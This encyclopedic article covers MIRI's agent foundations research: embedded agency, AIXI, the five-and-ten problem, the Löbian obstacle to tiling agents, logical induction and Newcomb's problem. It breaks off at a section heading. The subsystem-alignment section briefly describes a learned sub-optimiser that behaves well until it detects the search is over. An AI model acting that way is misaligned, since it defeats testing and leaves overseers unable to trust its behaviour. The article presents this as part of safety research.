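# MIRI's Agent Foundations research programme and its 2024 wind-down

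## The programme's question and the idea of an embedded agent

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means to reason, choose and have goals. Its researchers hope to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) understandable enough to be safe. Much of the field developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which made this research its main work in 2013. MIRI's agent foundations team left in June 2024. The central idea is the embedded agent, an agent that is a physical part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent that views the world from outside, and much of that theory fails for an embedded agent.

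### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He worked there alone for the first four years, and from 2006 most of the organisation's effort went into outreach, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research", Friendly AI being its term for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. It did so partly for practical reasons. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to publicise the risks of AI with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Good philosophical work on the subject was also hard to buy, whereas a clearly stated mathematical problem can interest a mathematician who doesn't care about AI risk. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI's posting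 it. MIRI held five workshops that year for 35 researchers, most of them graduate students, postdocs and independents.

A year later, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made the scientific case. The agenda took that title only in 2016, according to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein argued that good test results are poor grounds for believing a system is aligned. They cite a genetic algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have done this in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant.

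Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess to illustrate the kind of theory they thought was missing. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the whole tree, but a programmer who lacks the idea of it has little basis for trusting a shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent of Shannon's tree for general intelligence. They conceded that application has come before theory in many fields, but claimed that some theory has to come first where mistakes are deadly.

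MIRI later called this kind of work "deconfusion". In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) described it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused him at ten as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he could learn the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since then. Soares thought that "optimisation" and "aiming" an optimiser were still as poorly understood as infinity was before Cantor.

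Soares argued that engineers could reach general AI by brute optimisation without understanding what they were doing, but could not expect the result to have the goals they had selected for. He reasoned from evolution, which has no understanding and produced human intelligence by selecting hard for genetic fitness, yet humans pursue ice cream and use birth control. The theory is less needed if engineers can find and correct such mismatches as they go.

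### The agent outside the world

In the textbook picture, a rational agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be and a utility to every outcome, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. This picture assumes that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including the result of any computation it can describe, because probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. It also assumes that the agent is outside the world and that its action is an input to the world.

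Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is the most complete version of this ideal. At each step *k* it picks an action *a*, and the environment sends back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. AIXI's choice is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, *U* is a universal computer that runs it, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. AIXI keeps every program that fits the history and gives shorter ones more weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. The bracket adds up the rewards through a final step *m*. The alternating sums and maxima cover the steps in between: the sums average over what the environment might send back, and the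 maxima assume AIXI takes the best action at each later step.

If a hypothesis starts with a share π of the total weight, such an agent's total log loss over the whole future is guaranteed not to exceed that hypothesis's by more than log(1/π). For a hypothesis that starts with one thousandth of the weight, the total difference is at most about ten bits.

No one can build a machine like AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2018), first published as a hand-drawn online series, explains why with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. The paper version (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) lists what follows from her position: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she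 is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. AIXI is like Alexei. Its hypotheses cannot include a world that contains AIXI, because they cover only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy's problems differ in kind from Alexei's, so a better approximation to AIXI would not help with them. They accept that nobody meant to run AIXI, and their complaint is not just that it idealises, since all theories do. They thought developers would be in a bad position if they still had the wrong basic concepts when they built powerful optimisers, but they said they did not expect some future system to fail because it was "bad at counterfactuals".

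### Decision theory: five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant drew four areas of research from Emmy's difficulties, and they insist that the four are aspects of one problem. One area is decision theory, by which they mean the study of how an agent can pick the best action when its action is just one more fact about the world. Alexei has a function from button presses to outcomes and looks for the press with the best outcome, but Emmy has no such function because she will in fact take only one action.

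In their example, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability of taking the five is zero. Calculating the expected value of taking the five requires dividing by that probability, which gives 0/0. An agent that works by logical proof avoids this division but can do worse.

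The agent's program is A and the world's program is U. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A has the source code of both. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns *x*, and if A returns 10 then U returns *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it returns 5. If it finds none, it returns 10. One would expect the search to fail, so that A and U both return 10.

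The agent takes the five because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system of ordinary strength can prove □P → P, which means "if P is provable then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Here, P is the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, A finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
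2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not return 10. In ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Hence if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, since it has the source code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. A finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

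The agent has made no logical error. The statement "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true because the agent does not take the ten. More time to think will not help, because the extra time lets it find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. An agent that looks for short proofs first, and takes whichever action the first proof favours, gets the ten in this tiny world. If the world's program is harder to predict, however, the spurious proof becomes the shorter one. An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own hardware gives each action a non-zero probability, so it avoids dividing by zero, but it then evaluates the action it wouldn't normally take as something it would do only with damaged circuits. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at unpredictable moments, lets it learn from experience. But a rare random act can have different consequences from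 a policy. For example, a would-be security guard might benefit from one unpredictable theft, but an interviewer who can read his source code won't hire him if he has a policy of stealing.

The agent lacks a sound logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had given a different output. There seems to be no puzzle from outside, because whoever states the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can imagine putting another agent in its place. The lack of a sound logical counterfactual also matters in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

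### World-models that fit inside the world

The study of embedded world-models concerns how an agent can have useful beliefs about a world too big for it to represent. The agent's model is also part of that world and can affect it. For example, if builders look at a map of an unfinished road and then build the road to contradict it, no map they are shown can be correct.

Bayesian learning normally assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true world. Without that assumption, the guarantee about predictions still holds, but the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities need not match frequencies. When several agents model one another, the assumption can be contradictory. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players cannot each predict the other well enough to win more often than they lose.

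Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this in 2015 with reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle itself. It answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Agents with access to a reflective oracle can model each other without an infinite regress. These agents still need unlimited computing power, and so they know every consequence of their beliefs. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does not require unlimited computing power.

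A version of this problem also arises for goals. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system whose task is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as an arrangement of atoms. If the system's best model of the world is quantum mechanical and doesn't include atoms among its basic objects, there must be some way to identify which parts of the model represent diamond.

### Robust delegation and the Löbian obstacle

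An agent too limited for its task may build a more capable successor, or become one by learning. Robust delegation is the problem of ensuring that the successor still serves the original agent's goals. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), it absorbed most of what the institute had earlier tracked as Vingean reflection, value learning and error tolerance. Vingean reflection means trusting an agent whose particular actions one cannot predict, as a traveller who has planned only the route to a new city trusts their later self to handle each step sensibly.

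A second difficulty is that the successor may optimise a measure of the goal until the measure no longer tracks the goal, a form of Goodhart's law. Taylor's partial answer was the quantilizer, which takes a set of actions that people already trust on average, ranks them, and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. If the average error across the trusted set is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*, so choosing from the best one per cent multiplies the risk by no more than a hundred. However, nothing in this design leads a quantilizer to build another quantilizer as its successor.

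MIRI used the term "tiling" for preserving chosen properties through self-modification, after the way a pattern repeats across a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied tiling in agents that act only on proofs, and again ran into Löb's theorem. Suppose a parent agent reasons in a proof system T and considers building a child that also uses T. The child will act only when it has proved in T that the act is safe, and the parent can verify this rule by reading the child's code. But the parent also needs to conclude that the child's acts will be safe, without checking the child's proofs one by one. To do that, it must be able to step from "T proves this" to "this is true" for statements it has not proved itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that allows this step for every statement can prove every statement, including false ones. The Löbian obstacle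 is that the parent cannot conclude that the child is reliable without becoming inconsistent, even though the child is as reliable as the parent.

The parent could give the child a weaker system, whose consistency it can prove. But then each generation reasons less well than the last, and after finitely many steps no further trust is possible. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff presented two ways to avoid this decline, but both work only in a technical sense. The first uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which supports trust in the next if a certain condition is met. The condition holds at every stage, but none of the theories can prove that it always will, and in the standard example the theories imply that ordinary set theory is contradictory. In the second, Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", trust depends on an unspecified number that drops by one with each generation.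 An outside observer can see that the number may be arbitrarily large, but it is unclear what the number would mean to the agent. Trusting without any such grounds leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because its future self can always do it.

In 2018 Soares reported that he had found a solution to the original version of the problem by accident while working on something else, and promised a paper "eventually". Another approach is to reason with probabilities instead of proofs, because Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) applied this approach to updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's rule that an agent should do whatever it would earlier have wanted to commit to. As far as they knew, nobody had published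 a tiling theorem for updateless decision theory before.

Demski and colleagues' simplest result covers an agent that chooses its whole policy, a response to every possible observation, in one calculation. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, the agent has no reason to prefer a plan that involves self-modification, because another plan produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues rightly find this unsatisfying, since a single calculation settles everything and no part of the agent has to trust another. An agent that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, but it can get stuck with a worse outcome. For example, it might be offered ten dollars for pressing a green button twice or five for pressing a red one twice, with its memory wiped between presses. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and gets five dollars instead of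 ten. The second theorem assumes that such cases don't arise. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and go on to look for weaker ones.

### Subsystem alignment

The last of the four areas, subsystem alignment, is the problem of building an agent out of parts that do not work against it or each other. A house-building system might create a helper whose only goal is to build stairs, and end up with stairs that make the house worse. Unintended helpers are harder to deal with. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that is itself an optimiser, with a goal that was merely correlated with the intended one during the search. Such a program might behave well until it detects that the search is over.

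Demski and Garrabrant use a small calculation to show how little testing can establish here. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the longest wait before it appears is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Watching long enough to be sure is therefore hopeless in general, and averaging over all programs of that length barely helps. The calculation applies to observers who cannot understand the code at all. Partial understanding would weaken the result, which is one reason Demski and Garrabrant list transparency among the topics in this area.

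### The researchers up to 2018

Yudkowsky had worked on most of these problems before there was a team. His timeless decision theory dates from about 2005, and his early work on self-modifying agents, some of it with Herreshoff, from 2003 to 2009. Soares taught himself much of the mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended courses, attended a workshop in 2013, and became executive director in 2015. Besides the agenda, he worked on corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction) and, with Yudkowsky, on functional decision theory. Fallenstein wrote the 2013 note on the five-and-ten problem and was responsible for much of the work on Vingean reflection and reflective oracles. Taylor's work was closer to machine learning. She was the lead author of a second agenda on that subject, which was assigned about half of the institute's research time, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016).

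Garrabrant led the work on logical induction, with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor as co-authors. Critch also proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited time and memory, and used it to show how programs that can read each other's code may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Demski took part in the 2013 workshops and later joined the staff. Sam Eisenstat devised a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that nobody can push the probabilities up and down indefinitely by choosing which theorems to prove first. Demski wrote it up in 2018 as "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated".

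### Formal work since *Embedded Agency*

Garrabrant's next two projects tried to replace assumptions that *Embedded Agency* had only criticised. Cartesian frames, from 2020, treat the line between agent and environment as a choice. A frame consists of a set of things the agent might do, a set of ways the environment might be, and a table giving the resulting world for each pair. The same worlds allow many frames. For example, the agent can be a football team, or it can be one player, with the teammates counted as environment. Some facts about agency become theorems in this framework, including that no agent both observes and controls the same thing relative to one frame. An agent observes whether it rains if it can carry out any plan of the form "if it rains do this, otherwise do that". If it could also decide whether it rains, it could carry out the plan "if it rains, prevent rain; otherwise,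 cause it", which is contradictory.

Finite factored sets, from 2021, do something similar for time. Standard methods of causal inference begin with a list of variables, whereas Garrabrant begins with a set of possibilities and asks how it could break down into independent factors. For example, if two yes-or-no facts, X and Y, are correlated, but X is independent of whether X and Y agree, then the natural factors are X and whether they agree. Y depends on both factors and X on only one, so under the theory X comes before Y. Neither framework solves the five-and-ten problem, because neither specifies how an agent should choose.

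Other researchers returned to AIXI. The most direct way to embed it is to have it predict its own actions and observations as one sequence under one set of laws. Many people assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined whether it does in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their test environment repeats each action back to the agent, and they proved that for some sequences of actions the modified AIXI never properly learns this, while the original does. The result is limited because these sequences are uncomputable and come from an imagined adversary, and the agent's own policy might never produce one. The predictor also leaves some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that stop. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores learning in every deterministic environment, but it is an open question whether anything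 similar holds for random ones.

Wyeth and Hutter have a higher opinion of the version of AIXI that MIRI's researchers built on reflective oracles, which they call "perhaps underappreciated", and a group working mainly at Google has since developed it further. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where classical game theory prescribes defection. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a preference for simple universes makes an agent expect others to resemble it, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description. With reflective oracles, their agents can include each other among their hypotheses and predict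 each other consistently. This deals with the self-reference in Emmy's situation but not with her being smaller than the world she has to model, since the idealised agents still start from a prior over all computable universes. Wyeth and Hutter count unbounded computation as the one serious limitation of the reflective approach.

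## Logical induction and uncertainty about unproved statements

An embedded agent cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it needs a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Probability theory does not provide one. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, because in logic a true statement is implied by every statement. A reasoner that obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of B as of A whenever A implies B, so it must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1+1=2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

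*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from the ordinary kind using the example of a computer whose program the reasoner knows. The reasoner can't deduce the output if it depends on an unseen coin toss, but can, given enough time, if the program computes whether a distant digit of π is even. Some earlier proposals let a reasoner ignore an implication until someone proves it, but they don't settle what probability to assign in the meantime. A good theory should give the sensible answer, which is about 10% for "this digit is a 7".

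Garrabrant and colleagues adapted an old argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who violates them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is far too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker can build a Dutch book from a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't know. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore restricted the bookmakers to strategies that a computer can produce in a reasonable time.

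### Prices, proofs and traders

In their framework, a reasoner's probabilities are prices. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The reasoner is like a market maker who must buy or sell shares at the listed prices.

A deductive process runs alongside the market, adding newly proved statements day by day. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A trader is a rule for which shares to buy and sell each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its strategy for day *n* can be produced in time polynomial in *n*.

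Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so shares in them never pay out, and the definition of profit has to value them anyway. A "world" here is any assignment of true or false to all statements. It is plausible on day *n* if it agrees with everything the deductive process has produced by then and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's plausible net worth is its cash balance plus the value of its shares in some plausible world. The trader exploits the market if the following set of values is bounded below but not above:

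$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

Here *T*ᵢ is the trade on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and 𝒫𝒞(*D*ₙ) is the set of worlds plausible on day *n*. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor and proved that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

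Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world, so its net worth could be as low as −$4.50. On day 10 its ten shares have cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible world. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, bringing its profit to $500 by day 1,000. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

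A trader can also profit from statements that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process produces "φ or ψ", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore has to respect the logical relations between statements, even undecidable ones.

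Because of the lower bound, a trader whose possible losses grow without limit does not count as an exploiter, even if it makes money every round. For example, a trader might buy ten shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with a hundred and then a thousand.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The prices have to withstand traders who react to them, and this circularity could make the task impossible. One example is the statement "my price is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and anyone who buys shares in it makes money. If the price is 50 cents or more, it is false and anyone who sells makes money. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore have a profitable trade at every price.

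Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to vary continuously with prices. A trader might buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51, but at some price in between it must do neither. In effect, it responds to prices with only finite precision.

The algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker handles a single trader. It starts from a rule for adjusting prices, which adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices (or subtracts the number it would sell) and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

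$$\text{fix}(\mathbb{V})(\phi) = \max\big(0, \min(1, \mathbb{V}(\phi) + T_n[\phi])\big)$$

*T*ₙ[φ] is the trader's order for φ at prices 𝕍. This rule is continuous because trades are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a statement, buys it for a dollar or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit. The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through rational price lists until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. These gains add up to less than a dollar over all days.

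Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of *b* dollars. It scales down any trade that could push the trader's losses past *b* in some plausible world, and stops the trader once those losses could have reached *b*. A trader that never comes near the limit is unaffected.

TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into one. It lists them by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and treats a program that fails to produce a valid strategy in time as making no trade. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and gives the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2 in total. If some trader could make unlimited profits within a budget, the firm would receive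 a fixed fraction of them, so its profits would be unlimited too.

Each day the algorithm runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm. The firm can never gain as much as a dollar, so no trader inside it exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and computer scientists had asked of good reasoning about logic. They built the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and showed that ten more follow. They proved each of the ten by showing that some efficient trader could exploit prices that lacked the property.

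The price of every statement converges, for example. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the consistent ways of completing the axioms, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0. An undecidable statement has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price sank towards zero, a trader with one dollar could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on, and in some plausible world each share would be worth a dollar.

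A good reasoner needs more than coherence in the limit, which an algorithm that Demski published in 2012 already had. How prices behave before proofs are found matters more. Under provability induction, if a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then the price of φₙ on day *n* approaches 1, however long the proofs take.

For example, take a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Each statement "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but for large *n* the run may take longer than anyone can wait. Consider a trader that buys a share whenever the day's statement is priced at less than 90 cents, waits for the proof, collects a dollar and starts again. It never has more than one dollar at risk and gains at least ten cents each time. If the price fell below 90 cents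 on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. Because the market cannot be exploited, the price must eventually stay at or above 90 cents, and the same holds for any threshold below a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who had checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas that he could trust new ones before he had a proof.

The separate statements "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" do not form a sequence of theorems, but their prices come to add up to about a dollar well before anyone can tell which is true.

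The digits of π also illustrate the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies. Let the *n*th statement be that a certain digit is a 7, where the digit's position grows too fast with *n* for anyone to compute the digit by day *n*. Suppose a tenth of the statements are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion. Then the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. Each statement's price still moves to $0 or $1 later, when its digit is computed.

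Judging such a reasoner by its record can mislead. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit determines whether all the statements in a block are true or false. The right price is 50 cents throughout, but it looks far too low after a long block of true statements and far too high after the next block of false ones. The calibration theorem allows for such swings. If the market keeps pricing statements at about 80 cents, and the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

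A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own prices. Faced with a sequence of statements of the form "my price on day *n* is below 50 cents", it sets prices that converge on 50 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell on which side they will fall. It also trusts its later judgement. Stated loosely, the self-trust theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

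A logical inductor already assigns φ a probability of about 95% or more, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 95%. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above *p*" with one that phases in gradually. With a sharp condition, the theorem would be false for the self-referring statements, because a statement that its own probability is not high is certainly false if that probability is high.

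This is a probabilistic counterpart to the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for agents that act only on proofs. For any computable function *f*, the inductor on day *n* assigns a probability approaching 1, as *n* grows, to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. But the probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length stays below 1.

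### Limits of the result

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches by brute force through price lists and runs an ever-growing collection of traders. It also has no way to prioritise questions, so an agent that needs a single answer before it acts cannot direct the computation to that question.

Nearly all of the guarantees concern what happens eventually. One theorem shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to zero on the 23rd day, so the criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day.

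A better algorithm could not supply a general deadline either. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. One could then test any statement by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. An unprovable statement would eventually miss a deadline, because its price settles below a dollar. This test would decide which statements are provable, and no program can do that.

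A logical inductor also lacks Gaifman inductivity, a property that the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. It requires a reasoner to approach certainty about a true generalisation as it sees more and more instances, and eventually all of them. Take a program that runs forever, though the axioms cannot prove it. The inductor learns not to expect the program to stop within any computable number of steps, but its probability that the program never stops stays below 1. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that Gaifman inductivity conflicts with being computable, undogmatic and even weakly coherent, so any computable method must lack at least one of the other three properties.

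Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the way their algorithm updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". Prices move because of the combined activity of many traders, and there need not be a readable chain of reasons for a change. Critch's slides, also titled *Logical Induction*, point to another gap, the lack of axioms that characterise an ideal reasoner under logical uncertainty. Probability theory and expected-utility theory each have such axioms, but the slides show three question marks in their place for logical uncertainty.

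### Is "eventually" good enough?

A blogger named Rob made the most searching criticism in the discussion *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. He accepted the theorems but argued that the criterion is too weak, because it rules out unlimited profits for a trader without limiting how long the market takes to close the gap that the trader was using. Prices come to reflect each pattern eventually, but there may be no single day by which they reflect all patterns, or even most of the ones that matter. On any given day, the firm includes only finitely many traders.

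Rob imagined a version of the algorithm that stops adding traders after some number so large that nobody would live to see the output change. None of the paper's guarantees would hold for this version, so he concluded that they cannot be what makes the algorithm good or bad in practice. He compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order eventually gets arbitrarily close to the answer, as Newton's method does, but only Newton's method is useful.

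One respondent, who had written a related paper on forecasting, said that complexity theory and statistical learning theory are full of asymptotic results, and that the paper offers an existence proof rather than a practical tool. No learner can be guaranteed to be right about everything by a fixed date, because two hypotheses that first disagree on day one million look the same until then. The respondent also thought the order of the traders need not be arbitrary, since one could favour those with short programs, as Solomonoff induction favours short hypotheses. Another participant, Alex, thought the comparison with complexity theory was too generous, because a slow algorithm at least comes with a running time, whereas no computable function gives the waiting time here.

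Another reply was that Rob was asking for the impossible. Someone can always write a trader with a hard mathematical fact built in, and that trader will make money from any market that has not yet discovered the fact. One can only limit how much each trader wins in total, which limits the number of mistakes but doesn't show when they will happen.

The construction does give such a limit. The firm gains less than $1 and its other accounts lose at most $2 in total, so the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* can win no more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If that trader gains ten cents each time it buys an underpriced theorem, it can do so about 63 million times before the market has learned the pattern. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit in dollars has 31 digits.

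Rob was right that meeting the criterion gives almost no information about performance within a human lifetime, but, as his critics argued, no criterion of this general kind could guarantee much more. The two sides ended up with fairly similar views. The forecasting researcher agreed that the property is too weak alone, but valued it as a necessary and non-trivial step towards stronger ones. The respondent who defended the limit on winnings used logical induction in research, but still doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like it, partly because fixed points are so hard to compute.

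### From beliefs to decisions and arguments

Later work took up some of these gaps. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, deals with choices rather than beliefs. Its agent faces a series of decision problems, some of which may involve distant digits of π or other agents that predict it. Hypotheses replace the traders of logical induction, and each recommends an action and promises a reward. Under the paper's definition, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the rewards they promise. Like logical induction, the theory describes long-run behaviour. The agent learns to value a bet on pseudorandom digits at its average payoff, much as a logical inductor learns to price one.

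In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, looked for an algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from a list of informal arguments about it. The algorithm would treat the parts of a problem as unrelated until it was given an argument that they were connected, and would then revise its estimate. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate how many twin primes there should be. The researchers hoped to apply such arguments to neural networks, whose behaviour is usually too complicated to prove anything about. They left open whether a general algorithm of this kind exists.

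## Functional decision theory and the problem of predicted choices

Anyone who understands how an embedded agent works can forecast what it will do, so others may act on that forecast before the agent chooses. Philosophers study this situation through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied her and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. The predictor has been right 99% of the time.

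If she takes only the opaque box, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so she gets $990,000 on average. If she takes both, she has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, which averages $11,000. But the predictor filled the boxes before she walked in, so taking both leaves her $1,000 richer than taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty.

Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act that would be the best news. They take one box, because learning that they had done so would make it very likely that they were rich. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act with the best causal effects. They take both boxes, because nothing they do now can change what is inside. The predictor usually foresees this, so they usually leave with $1,000. With these sums, EDT favours taking one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time,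 so the conflict doesn't depend on near-perfect prediction.

### Choosing an output instead of an act

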